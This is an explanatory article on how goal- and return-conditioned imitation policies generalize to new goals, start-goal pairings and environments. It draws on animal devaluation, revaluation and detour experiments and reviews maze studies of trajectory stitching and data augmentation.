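# How outcome-conditioned policies generalize to new goals and environments

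## Outcome-conditioned policies and the kinds of novelty they are tested on

An outcome-conditioned policy is a machine-learning model that takes a description of a desired outcome and an observation of the current situation, and outputs an action. The description may be a photograph of a tidied table, a score to reach in a video game, a constraint to respect, or a sentence such as "open the drawer". These models come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent usually improves through trial, error and reward, but they learn mainly by imitation. The trainer collects recordings of behaviour, identifies the outcome reached in each one, and trains the model to predict the actions that led there. A user can then specify an outcome and run the model.

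These models are simple to train and often do well on outcomes that the recordings contain. It is less clear how they handle goals, combinations of goals or places that the recordings lack. A model that succeeds in such a case may have combined things it had learned in order to reach the new goal, or it may have repeated an old routine that happened to produce the right outcome.

### How a recording becomes training data

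A state describes the situation at one moment, a trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and a policy is the rule (here a neural network) that maps inputs to actions.

Suppose an operator sends a robot on a grid to square F. It starts at A, moves east to B, east again to C, north to D and east to E, where it runs out of time. The recording has five steps, one for each square. Although the robot never reached F, the recording is a good demonstration of how to get from A to E. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) builds a training method on this observation. The method discards the original command and labels each action with the states that came after it, which is called relabelling.

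| State | Recorded action | Later states that serve as goal labels | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | east | B, C, D, E | 4 |
| B | east | C, D, E | 3 |
| C | north | D, E | 2 |
| D | east | E | 1 |

The five-step recording yields ten training triples, and a recording of T steps yields T(T−1)/2. (The robot's action at E is not used, since no later state follows.) The triple (A, east, E) means that when the robot is at A and the goal is E, the action to imitate is east. Training adjusts the network to give the recorded actions a high probability. If the untrained network assigns 0.25 to each of the four directions, this triple contributes log 0.25, about −1.39, to the total score. Once the network assigns 0.9 to east, the contribution rises to about −0.11.

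*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) lets the outcome ω be any function of the trajectory, including a goal state, and expresses all such methods as one objective: maximize the sum, over all recorded steps, of log π(a | s, ω), the log-probability that the policy π gives to the recorded action a in state s under the label ω. In every group of tasks tested, a plain two-layer network trained this way performed about as well as much more complex methods, though it was comparatively weak on data from random behaviour.

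*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards still to come, as the label. If the grid robot receives −1 at every square until it stands on E, the labels are −4 at A, −3 at B, −2 at C and −1 at D. The user gives the trained model a desired return, and the program subtracts each new reward from it.

Labeling actions with sentences takes more work, because no program can derive an instruction from a later state. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) showed people short clips of a simulated robot that an operator had steered in free play, and asked what instruction would take the robot from the first frame to the last. They labeled every action in the clip with that instruction. Fewer than 1% of the data needed such labels. They labeled the rest with images of later states and trained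 a single policy on both kinds of label.

*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) objects that relabelling supplies only positive examples. When the network aims for F but reaches E, it learns that its moves led to E but not that they missed F.

Another, less obvious gap is that the objective doesn't require the network to use the goal label. If every recording that passes through C goes north, a network that ignores the goal scores as well at C as one that uses it. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) measure the mutual information between action and goal given the state, which is how much knowing the goal helps predict the action once the state is known. Under ordinary relabelling, this quantity never rises as the goal lies further ahead. For instance, three objects can be put in their places in six different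 orders, and a picture of the final arrangement doesn't show which one the robot moved first.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by training policies on increasingly distant goals, then using a perfect planner to give them only nearby subgoals. The imitation policies trained on distant goals did badly even on the nearby ones. Their actions had also become less sensitive to small changes in the goal and more sensitive to the current state. Training such policies to copy the sensitivities of a policy trained on short-range goals improved their performance, which suggests that the lost sensitivity to the goal had helped cause the poor results. So a policy can receive a goal as input without that goal governing its actions.

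### Five ways for a test to be new

*A new pairing of a seen start and a seen goal.* Suppose the grid also has recordings that start at G, some going north to C and then east to H, and others leaving G to the west. The start G and the goal E now both occur in the data, but no recording runs from one to the other. A robot at G with the command E has to go north to C and then north again. Researchers call this solution stitching. In *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) point out that more data from the same sources need not help, because the missing pair may never appear however long one records. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026), plain imitation averaged 31% success on navigation tasks of this type, which rose to 79% when a learned model of the world supplied additional, imagined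 goals for training.

Some tests combine conditions that the policy has seen only separately. For example, a robot may have handled carrots and sponges in training without ever putting a carrot on a sponge. Another test might apply two constraints together when each appeared alone in training. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) ranks such tests as easier than those that require values outside the training range.

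One kind of novelty is a longer horizon, where the policy trains on nearby goals and is tested on distant ones. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) define success to mean that a policy that is optimal for all pairs of states closer than some distance must also be optimal for all other pairs. They prove that this is possible for policies with planning invariance, which means that the policy takes the same action towards a far goal as towards a suitable waypoint on the way there. Competence at one distance then carries over to twice that distance, then to four times, and so on. The proof assumes that the short trips cover every part of the space, so it does not apply to unvisited territory. Most distant pairs are also new pairings of start and goal, although new pairings can be close together too.

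With *a goal or task type never seen*, the requested outcome itself lies outside the training data. According to the survey, there is no reason to expect standard methods to cope with entirely unseen values. Adding structure can help. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot policy that looks up a related training example and models how the action should change with the difference between that example and the new request. On five simulated tasks, it succeeded in 79% of trials with goals outside the training range, 2.63 times the rate of a comparable ordinary policy. The method works only if that difference affects behaviour in a regular way that the demonstrations already reveal, which may not be true of a wholly new type of task.

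*A new environment.* The environment can change even when the goal is one seen in training. If a wall is added between C and D, the triple (C, north, E) is still a correct record of where north once led, but north is now the wrong action for reaching E. A new environment can therefore make the training labels false, whereas the other four kinds of novelty only leave gaps between them.

### Two explanations of one success

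A policy could pass one of these tests for either of two reasons. On the outcome-control explanation, the commanded outcome determines which pieces of behaviour the policy selects and how it combines them. On the context-trigger explanation, something in the input, such as the room, the starting position, or the wording of the command, resembles the training data and triggers the behaviour that usually went with it.

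The last possibility is easy to overlook because a policy that reacts to commands looks as if it obeys them. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe both possibilities for robots in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*. A grounded policy works out what the instruction refers to, finds it in the current scene and acts on it. An instruction-keyed policy matches the instruction to the nearest one in its training data and executes the movement paired with that one, while still using camera input to correct the details. Chen, Hou and colleagues call the resulting failure instruction-action binding. If each training instruction came with only one kind of movement, both policies fit the demonstrations equally well, so we can't tell them apart by their training scores.

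A policy can reuse old fragments while pursuing a goal, so reuse is not evidence for the context-trigger explanation. The robot that travels from G to E combines pieces of two recordings, and every move it makes appears in them, but it may still turn at C because the command was E. Planning invariance, which looks like a mark of good goal pursuit, means treating a far goal like a nearer, more familiar one. Jung and colleagues designed their policy to consult an old example for every new request, but what it does with the example depends on the goal.

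A new route also doesn't prove that the commanded outcome controls the policy's behavior. If most recordings leave both G and C by the north, a policy that ignores the goal may well travel from G through C to E, even if nobody recorded that trip. A more informative test is to command H instead and see what the policy does at C.

Return labels raise the same difficulty. *Decision Transformer* tests whether its model merely imitates the better part of its data by comparing it with plain imitation of only the best 10%, 25% or 40% of recorded steps, ranked by the return of their episode. Where data were plentiful, plain imitation could match or beat more elaborate methods, and on most tasks the model did about as well as the best of these selections. A command for a high return may therefore work by selecting a subset of the recorded behaviour. This is a modest form of control, and it leaves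 open whether the command can also produce combinations that the data lack.

### Changes that a replay survives

The explanations can be separated by whether the right action changes. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* distinguishes nuisance changes, which alter the wording, appearance or scene but not the action needed for success, from counterfactual changes, which require a different action.

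*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It calls a change behavioural if an imaginary expert would now act differently, regardless of how much the input differs. If the original instruction is "put carrot on plate", asking for "the orange object" instead of the carrot is a nuisance change, even though the robot must now connect a colour with a thing. Asking the robot to put the carrot in the sink is a counterfactual change, although the instruction looks hardly more different from the original. A new tablecloth is a nuisance change, and a new position for the carrot is a counterfactual one.

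A robot that has learned from demonstrations to put a bowl on a cabinet may still succeed when a tester rewords the instruction or changes the bowl's colour. Outcome control and replay of the familiar movement both predict this success, so it favours neither explanation. Asking for a plate on the cabinet, with both objects in view, can reveal a replay that these changes cannot. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a robot policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to motor actions), could respond to that request by placing the bowl, with a clean grasp and a path much like its demonstrations.

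A whole benchmark can have the same weakness as the first test. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran robot policies without instructions on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks. π0.5 still succeeded in 51.7% of trials, compared with 96.9% when given instructions, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 69.1%, compared with 97.1%. In most LIBERO tasks, a policy can infer the task from the scene. In the one group where ten tasks share a single scene, both models' success rates without instructions fell to about 10%, roughly what picking one of the ten at random would achieve. High scores on the other groups are therefore weak evidence that a policy follows instructions.

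Failures need the same care, because a policy may choose the right behaviour but execute it badly. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore recorded separately whether the robot approached the correct object with its gripper, grasped it, and completed the task. On average, a fine-tuned version of π0, an earlier relative of π0.5, approached the correct object 84.5% of the time, grasped it 54.4%, and completed the task 30.4%. When only the destination object was unfamiliar, the robot approached the correct object every time but completed the task in only 24.4% of trials.

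Coming close to the object to be picked up is a lenient criterion, and it doesn't test where the robot puts the object. *When Vision Overrides Language* uses a somewhat stricter criterion, contact with the object named in the instruction. Either is better than success rate alone, which gives zero both to a robot that drops the plate it was told to move and to one that neatly delivers the bowl instead. Dropping the plate is compatible with outcome control and poor motor skill, but delivering the bowl is much harder to reconcile with outcome control.

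## Devaluation, revaluation and detours: tests for goal-directed action in animals and machines

Psychologists who study animals face a similar choice between explanations. A rat that presses a lever and gets food may press because it wants the food and expects the lever to produce it, or because the sight of the lever triggers a movement that food rewarded in the past. Psychologists call the first kind of action goal-directed and the second habitual. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that the same action can come from either source or both at once, which makes the source hard to infer by watching. Psychologists usually test for the difference by changing the outcome while keeping the trigger the same.

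### Making the food worthless

Outcome devaluation has three phases. First, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then removes the lever and devalues the food, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever, but pressing it no longer delivers food.

The lever must be absent in the second phase so that the rat can't learn directly that pressing leads to illness. The food must be absent in the third so that the rat can't learn from each press what it now gets. All rats eventually press less when no food arrives, so the test compares these rats with controls whose food kept its value. A rat can press less than the controls only by combining two facts it learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that this food is no longer worth having.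 A habit involves no expectation of food, so a rat acting from habit should press as much as the controls.

Adams and Dickinson published experiments of this kind from 1981 onwards. According to *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), moderately trained animals pressed less once the food had lost its value, but extensively trained animals kept pressing. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) describes the same persistence after experimenters had paired the food with lithium chloride. Lesion studies suggest that long practice shifts control to a different brain circuit. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) reports that overtrained rodents with damage to the dorsolateral striatum still adjust to devaluation, while damage to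 the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum prevents the adjustment.

Long training has a less reliable effect in people. Schulz and Scheuber report in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) that De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in healthy volunteers by overtraining them, and failed each time. Researchers also disagree about what a habit is. One view is that it rests on a stored estimate of the action's value, and a more recent view is that it forms through repetition alone. The second view is closer to how a policy trained by imitation works, since such a policy learns how often an action occurred with a situation and a label, not the action's value.

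Measuring persistence cannot replace a devaluation test. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) considers counting how many times a language model measures a block's height before it settles on an estimate. Because language models can get stuck repeating an output, a high count may reflect either habit or deliberation.

### Changing the reward or changing the route

An animal can pass a devaluation test without planning. Carvalho and colleagues explain why using two short routes, which we can picture as paths through a six-room building. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which holds $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which holds $1. Someone who has walked both routes will prefer to start in room 1.

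The experimenter now changes the building and lets the person walk only the second half of each route, starting from room 3 or room 4. In reward revaluation, the two amounts swap, so room 5 holds $1 and room 6 holds $10. In transition revaluation, the money stays where it was but the doors change, so room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 leads to room 5. In both cases room 2 is now the better start, but the person has not returned to room 1 or room 2 since the change.

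Three kinds of learner respond differently. Suppose that each multiplies a reward by 0.9 for every extra step it takes to reach it.

A cached-value learner stores one number for each room, the total discounted reward it expects from there. This number is 0.9 × 10 = 9 for room 1 and 0.9 for room 2. The learner usually acquires these numbers by temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for one state towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Room 1's number changes only when the learner passes through room 1, so neither change affects it.

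Another learner stores, for each room s, how often it expects to visit every other room s′, with later visits counting for less. This table, M(s, s′), is the successor representation. The learner stores the rewards R(s′) separately and, when it has to choose, computes a room's value as the sum of M(s, s′) × R(s′) over all rooms. For room 1, the entries are 1 for room 3 and 0.9 for room 5. The learner gets the right answer when the money moves, because it updates R, but the wrong answer when the doors change, because the entry linking room 1 to room 5 is then out of date.

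A planner stores where each door leads and what each room holds, and works through the steps when it has to choose.

| Learner | After the money swaps: value of rooms 1 and 2 | After the doors swap: value of rooms 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | 9 and 0.9; enters room 1 (wrong) | 9 and 0.9; enters room 1 (wrong) |
| Successor representation | 0.9 and 9; enters room 2 (right) | 9 and 0.9; enters room 1 (wrong) |
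| Planner | 0.9 and 9; enters room 2 (right) | 0.9 and 9; enters room 2 (right) |

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* points out that researchers traditionally took success after either change as a sign of planning. The table shows that only the change of doors distinguishes a planner from a learner with stored predictions. Adams and Dickinson's experiments changed the value of the outcome but not the route to it, so they can't distinguish a planner from such a learner.

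Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) gave people a version of this task in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. Participants adapted to changes in both rewards and routes, but did significantly better when the rewards had changed. One possible reason is that people plan but learn about rewards faster than about routes. To check this, Momennejad and colleagues put a new reward in a place that participants had learned to avoid. Someone who avoids a place expects almost no visits to it, so in a successor representation even a large reward there barely changes the estimated value of going there. A planner would adapt to it as well as to any other new reward. Participants did about as badly as after a change of route. Carvalho and colleagues report that the experimenters inferred a mixture of planning and stored predictions.

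A larger experiment, reported in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026), complicates this. Of its 520 participants, 130 were low-risk drinkers who looked for cash in a virtual apartment with ten states. These 130 had all learned the best route before anything changed. When the rewards moved, they switched routes far more often than in a control condition that gave no reason to switch, but when the transitions changed, they switched no more often than in the control condition. Unlike the participants in 2017, they coped well with a new reward in a place they had rarely visited. Musial and colleagues found two possible explanations for this pattern: a successor representation learned as if the person wandered at random, and a planner that is slow to learn new transitions. The first fitted the data somewhat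 better, but they couldn't rule out the second.

These results suggest that a machine can fail a transition test while still pursuing a goal. A learner that walks into room 1 after the doors have changed may well be pursuing the $10, but using an outdated prediction of where room 1 leads. The failure is still evidence against flexible pursuit.

### Tolman's mazes and their machine versions

Tests of both kinds of change go back to Edward Tolman's maze experiments. In a latent-learning experiment, the animal first explores a maze without being rewarded for any particular route. Food then appears in one spot, and experimenters check whether the animal immediately takes the shortest route there. A learner with cached values can't, because no part of the maze had any value to store before the food appeared. Russek and colleagues class this as a change of reward, so success rules out cached values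 but not a successor representation.

*The detour problem in a stochastic environment* (Fakhari, Khodadadi and Busemeyer, 2017) describes a detour experiment in which Tolman and Honzik let rats learn three paths of different lengths to food and then blocked the shortest. A system that links places to movements could explain how a rat learns to turn right at a certain point, but Tolman and Honzik thought it couldn't explain how quickly the rats found the detours or how few errors they made. Blocking a path changes the transitions, so a prompt detour counts against a fixed successor representation as well as against cached values.

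Passing these tests doesn't prove that an animal plans at the moment of choice. Russek and colleagues describe variants of the successor representation that recompute some predictions when a choice comes up, or revise them between choices by replaying remembered experience. These variants can account for much more of the behaviour that psychologists had attributed to planning than the basic version can.

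Fakhari and colleagues also ran a human version on a four-by-seven grid with hidden obstacles and uncertain losses. In their first experiment, the best route was blocked on about a third of the test trials. The better of the two remaining routes was the longer one (worth 48 points on average, against 38.8), so choosing the shortest detour would have been a mistake. Most participants replanned successfully, and a planning model fit the data best of the twelve models compared. The start, goal and blockage stayed the same throughout that test, so practice may have contributed to some of the later detours.

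For artificial agents, the Animal-AI testbed recreates detour problems in a simulated physical world. The agent may start in one arm of an X-shaped maze with food in another, so it has to move away from the food to reach it. In the 2019 competition, the best entry solved 12 of 36 detour tasks, and the top ten solved 12% on average. Lehuger and Crosby (2021), in *Fixed β-VAE Encoding for Curious Exploration in Sparse Reward 3D Environments*, trained an agent that solved detour tasks no earlier agent had solved. They rewarded it for reaching food and for encountering situations it had failed to predict, and trained it in 40 simple arenas and then 18 X-mazes of increasing difficulty. Their early attempts, which did not use such a sequence, failed.

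The agent had therefore practised detours at length, unlike Tolman's rats, so its success is better evidence of a trained skill in getting round barriers than of an ability to revise a known route. The agents of 2019 and 2021 were also small networks trained by reward, and their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

### What the tests become when the goal is an input

An outcome-conditioned policy gets its goal from the user, which changes what we can learn from each test. For example, we could add a lobby to the building, from which the policy can enter room 1 or room 2, and train the policy by goal-conditioned behaviour cloning (supervised imitation with later states as goal labels) on recordings of both routes. In the lobby, the training data would pair the goal "room 5" with entering room 1 and the goal "room 6" with entering room 2.

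Responding to a new command is weaker evidence of goal-directed action than responding to devaluation. Suppose the $10 moves to room 6, the user asks for room 6, and the policy enters room 2. The user did the revaluing by asking for room 6, even though the policy's behavior looks like successful reward revaluation. A list with one movement for each command would also pass this test. A rat in a devaluation experiment gets no new command. It faces the same lever in the same box, so it can press less only because of what it has learned about the food.

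A policy that takes a desired return as its input can fail even this test. It has learned to associate a return of $10 with entering room 1. New recordings that start in rooms 3 and 4 can teach it which sums now follow from those rooms, but they add no labels for the choice in the lobby because none of them passes through it. Nothing in the new data therefore trains the policy to stop entering room 1 when asked for $10. In this respect it resembles the cached-value learner.

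Changing the doors is harder for both policies. The new recordings run from room 3 to room 6 and from room 4 to room 5. They don't correct the old example that links room 1 with room 5, so a policy given room 5 as its goal is likely to enter room 1 and end up in room 6. Like the successor representation, the goal-conditioned policy adapts to a new goal but not to a new route. To succeed, it would have to stitch the new step from room 4 to room 5 onto the old path from the lobby through room 2 to room 4. A network might manage this, but the training objective doesn't require it.

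Changing the route tests more than changing the command because the correct action changes while the command stays the same. A policy that only matches each command to a fixed movement will fail when a door is moved or, as in tests of a model that predicts taxi routes, a street is closed. But the test is fair only if the animal or policy can detect the change. The rat and the human volunteers experienced it in the middle phase. A policy whose weights are fixed needs information about the change in its inputs, such as an observation of the new door, a written description or a record. If the policy has trained on many layouts with visible doors, it may respond correctly without revising anything it had stored.

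Tests can also use an object that no longer serves a purpose as bait. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a grid with two equally good routes, one of which contained a useless key. The language-model agent reliably solved tasks in which a key opened the way to the goal, but useless keys also influenced its behaviour, perhaps because keys usually mean progress in games. An agent can therefore pursue the commanded goal while old associations also influence it, and its success rate alone might not reveal that influence.

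### A devaluation experiment for a language-model agent

To match the animal test more closely, an experimenter has to keep the command fixed and change the value of an outcome. Schulz and Scheuber proposed such an experiment in November 2026 but haven't run it. They want to know whether compulsive behaviour, the repetition of an action despite its unwanted consequences, comes from weak goal-directed control or from excessively strong habits.

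Two identical copies of the agent first train on a task that rewards their responses to cues, one briefly and the other at length. The experimenter then devalues the outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing the change, or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The experimenter then tests both copies without feedback, for the same reason that the rat gets no food during its test.

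If an agent keeps responding because its goal-directed control is weak, the length of training should make little difference, and the agent should know poorly which response earns which outcome. If it keeps responding because its habits are strong, the problem should appear only after long training, and that knowledge should be intact. Schulz and Scheuber add an intervention that silences the pathway in the network linking the cue directly to the response. This should restore sensitivity to the outcome if the cause is habit, but not if it is weak goal-directed control.

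They rely on the intervention because they think behaviour alone is weak evidence of how an agent computes its actions. Devaluation tasks are simple enough that many different computations can solve them. Language models raise a further difficulty because their training text describes how habits work, including the finding that habits persist after long practice. A model could therefore reproduce that pattern just by predicting text.

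Two controls address this. In the first, language models from other developers forecast the behavioural results, and a result they predict doesn't count in favour of either theory. The second uses a "told copy" of the agent, which reads a description of the training history but isn't trained on it. If the copy behaves like the trained agent, the experimenter can't attribute the behaviour to the training itself, because a description was enough to produce it. If the copy behaves differently, the training had an effect that the description did not. That second conclusion holds only if the copy can use such a description on some other task.

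These demands are strict because Schulz and Scheuber want evidence about a process in people. A test of outcome control can be less strict, because an agent that stops responding after reading that worthless outcomes aren't worth pursuing is still sensitive to the outcome. The test should then check whether the agent also stops when the outcome and setting are unlike anything it has read about.

Silencing the pathway would avoid the problem of text, because it changes the agent's network and leaves the input the same. It would be the counterpart of the lesions in the rodent studies. But it requires the network's habit and goal-directed components to be separable, and Schulz and Scheuber concede that they rarely are in current architectures.

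## Mazes and grids: reaching goals never paired with the starting point

To reach room 5 after the doors have changed, a policy has to join a newly recorded step to an old path. Researchers have studied this ability mostly in mazes and on grids, where a program can check that no recording runs from the tested start to the tested goal. These tests keep the map from the recordings and change only which start is paired with which goal.

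### Five states and a missing pair

Ghugare and colleagues illustrate the problem using a world with five states and two actions, up and right. One data-collecting policy starts at state 2 and always goes up, through 3 to 5. The other starts at state 1 and always goes right, through 3 to 4, so the two paths cross at state 3. An agent that enters 4 or 5 stays there. Each policy supplies half of the recordings, and relabelling turns the two kinds of recording into six training triples.

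| Recording | Triples (state, action, goal) |
|---|---|
| 2 → 3 → 5 | (2, up, 3), (2, up, 5), (3, up, 5) |
| 1 → 3 → 4 | (1, right, 3), (1, right, 4), (3, right, 4) |

State 2 and goal 4 both occur in the data, but never in the same triple. More recordings wouldn't change that, because the policy that starts at 2 never turns right at 3. Yet the data include both moves needed to get from 2 to 4, up from 2 and then right from 3.

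In a real dataset the two policies might be two people, or one person following two instructions, and the recordings usually don't show which was which. Ghugare and colleagues write h for this hidden information and β_h for the policy that acts on it. They then define a mixture policy,

β(a | s) = Σ_h β_h(a | s) p(h | s),

where p(h | s) is the probability that a visit to state s came from the policy β_h. The mixture policy in effect chooses afresh at every step which data collector to copy. At state 3 it goes up half the time and right half the time, so half of its runs from 2 end at 4.

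Combinatorial generalization is then a difference between two average success rates of the policy under test:

The difference is E[f(s, g)] when s and g are drawn from runs of β, minus E[f(s, g)] when they are drawn from runs of a single β_h.

Here f(s, g) is how often the tested policy gets from s to g. The first average includes trips that need stitching, and the second covers only trips of the kind seen in training. The difference between them is near zero for a policy that generalizes well, but also for one that fails everywhere, so interpreting it requires both averages.

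A lemma by Ghugare and colleagues shows that the two averages can weight pairs of states differently, even though, by an older theorem, the mixture policy visits each state exactly as often as the data collectors do on average. Their counterexample is the pair (2, 4). With a discount factor γ that makes later visits count for less, this pair has a weight of γ²(1−γ)/4 under the mixture policy, or about 2% of all pairs if γ is 0.9. (The paper prints (1−γ)²/4, an algebra error that doesn't affect the argument.) In the recordings, the pair's weight is zero for every γ. The usual guarantees of supervised learning concern new samples from the training distribution, so they don't cover a pair that this distribution excludes.

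### Passing value back from 4 to 3 to 2

Temporal-difference learning can find a route between the missing pair because it learns from single steps. Suppose that arriving at 4 earns a reward of 1 and that each extra step multiplies the reward by 0.9. A rightward recording contains the step from 3 to 4, which gives going right at 3 a value of 1. An upward recording contains the step from 2 to 3. The learner computes this step's value from its own estimate for state 3, which already reflects the rightward recording, so going up at 2 gets a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. This use of one estimate to update another is called bootstrapping.

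The figure of 0.9 assumes that the learner takes the best action at state 3, as Q-learning does. A learner that averages over the recorded actions gets 0.5 at state 3 and 0.45 at state 2. That is still more than zero, so the learner would still choose to go up.

Monte Carlo value learning uses only what happened later in the same recording. Every recording that leaves 2 ends at 5, so the method assigns no value to going up from 2 when the goal is 4. *GTRL* (2026) states that Monte Carlo methods don't inherit errors from earlier estimates, but they learn the value of the behaviour that produced the data rather than that of the best behaviour available.

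"Stitching" can also mean, more loosely, preferring a rare good path to a common bad one, or improving on the data collectors over several rounds. Ghugare and colleagues distinguish these abilities from finding a path between states that never appear in the same recording, and study only the last. The conventional view is that temporal-difference learners can find such paths and imitators can't. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the inability to stitch as the central limitation of Decision Transformer, a return-conditioned imitator.

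### Mazes in which the pairs are really new

Before 2024, the experimental evidence seemed to contradict this view. Policies trained by imitation had done very well on the mazes in D4RL, a standard collection of recorded behaviour whose creators designed the mazes to test stitching. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start and goal pairs used for testing already occurred in the data. The recorded agent's direction also depended largely on its location. In the top row of one maze it always moved right, so a policy could copy it correctly there without using the goal.

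They therefore recorded new data in the same mazes. Each data collector stayed in its own region, which overlapped only slightly with the others, and moved between random starts and goals so that its direction no longer depended on location alone. At test time, the agent started in one region and had to reach a goal in another. The agent was a ball pushed around the floor in three mazes and a simulated four-legged walker in three. Both Decision Transformer (given goals in place of returns) and the plain network from *RvS* performed poorly.

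Decision Transformer improved only slightly on the ball mazes when it trained on 10 million steps, ten times the original amount. This agrees with the five-state example, in which extra data can't supply the missing pair. Adding layers made no difference, but the model was small, with three layers by default, so this result doesn't show what a very large imitator would do.

In another task, an agent sees a room in first person and earns a reward of 1 for each of two keys it fetches. One data collector fetched only the first key and the other only the second, so no recorded trajectory had a return of 2. At test time, the agent was commanded to get a return of 2. An imitator that uses the command only to select among recorded trajectories can't achieve this.

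### Reaching the right goal while ignoring it

The imitators occasionally succeeded on new pairs, and Ghugare and colleagues looked for the reason in small worlds like the one above. They trained Decision Transformer on a five-state world ten times, each time from different random starting weights, and three of the ten models solved a start-goal pair not seen in training. Those three had learned to go up from the start state regardless of the goal, while the other seven had learned to go right whenever the goal was 4, regardless of the state. Both rules fit all the training data, because every triple from state 2 in the table has the action up and every triple with goal 4 has the action right.

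Ghugare and colleagues confirmed this by changing the input that the model supposedly ignored and checking that its output stayed the same. They then changed the data collection so that the right action at the start state depended on the goal, and all ten models failed. In a seven-state world, all ten models succeeded before a change of this kind and none succeeded afterwards.

The context-trigger explanation clearly fits this case, because three models joined two recordings into a new trip and the command had no influence on the crucial first step. Ghugare and colleagues compare the problem to a classifier that identifies water birds by the water behind them. The classifier can solve its problem by ignoring the background, but a navigator has to use both of its inputs.

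### Supplying the missing pairs

Since the trouble lies in the training pairs, one solution is to make more of them. Ghugare and colleagues call theirs temporal data augmentation. Before training, a clustering program sorts all recorded states into groups of neighbours. During training, half of the examples get a new goal in three steps:

1. Take an ordinary triple, such as (2, up, 3).
2. Pick a state from the same group as the goal, which may belong to another recording. Here it could be state 3 in a rightward recording.
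3. Replace the goal with a state that comes later in that other recording, here state 4.

The result is (2, up, 4), the triple that was missing however much data was recorded. The change takes about five lines of code. It improved the RvS network on five of the six ball and walker mazes and on all four image-based tasks, including the one with the two keys. It also improved Decision Transformer on three of the four image-based tasks. Across the ten environments, success rose by a factor of up to 2.5.

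The method depends on a measure of distance between states. Ghugare and colleagues used straight-line distance, which worked better than they expected on images but can group points on opposite sides of a wall. In *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) observed that, because of this, a policy trained with the method in one of the ball mazes reached the goal but often planned its path across walls. Reaching each new goal also involves crossing only one boundary between recordings, so trips that span five or six recordings remain largely uncovered.

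*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, from October 2026, replaces the clusters with a trained generator. The generator takes a state and an action and produces a state that the agent might occupy a random number of steps later. It also learns by bootstrapping, but it predicts states instead of values. Its training target is the actual next state with weight 1−γ and its own output from that next state with weight γ.

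In the five-state world, the generator's predictions for going up at 2 would sometimes be state 3 and otherwise be its predictions from 3. The predictions from 3 draw on every recording that passes through 3, including those that continue to 4. So the generator can produce 4 as a goal for going up at 2, and it can cross any number of boundaries in the same way.

This is slightly harder than the five-state world makes it look. The argument assumes that the next action comes from the mixture policy, but the actual program uses the next action in the recording, and a recording that starts at 2 always goes up at 3. Two recordings therefore connect only if they share a move as well as a state before they diverge, which often happens when they follow the same corridor.

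A generator that relies on its own predictions at every step also becomes inaccurate over long distances. In the mazes, its goals spread out too widely, and some lay in the opposite direction from the recorded movement. The final version therefore starts from a point a random number of steps ahead in the real recording and uses its own predictions only from there. Average success in four ball mazes shows how much the source of the extra goals matters.

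| Source of extra goals | Average success |
|---|---|
| None (plain imitation) | 31% |
| Generator trained only on real later states | 37% |
| Generator that bootstraps from the very next state | 45% |
| Model that predicts one step at a time | 46% |
| Clusters of neighbouring states | 50% |
| Generator that jumps ahead, then bootstraps | 79% |

In the largest maze, success rose from 0% to 54%. On two image-based mazes, the average rose from 29% to 56%, but the 29% is low because the imitator worked from compressed images. An ordinary image-based imitator scored 45%, and HIQL, a value-learning method that first chooses a nearby subgoal, scored 69%. In the manipulation tests, each recording showed a single action, such as placing one cube or pressing one button, but the tasks required several in a row. Success rose from 13% to 52%, higher than the 44% that plain imitation achieved with long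 recordings of free play.

These policies seem to use their goals. The best version reached 97% in the second-largest ball maze, which a policy that ignored the command could hardly do, because the recordings run between random places. It's less clear that the policies generalize to new pairs, because the generator supplies many such pairs as training examples before the test. The combining therefore largely happens before the policy acts. The paper also proves that training only on ideal generated goals amounts to one round of value-based improvement on the mixture policy. Its results therefore fit the conventional view quite well, since imitation succeeded on data prepared with temporal-difference learning, and a generator without bootstrapping added little.

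### Moving boxes without temporal differences

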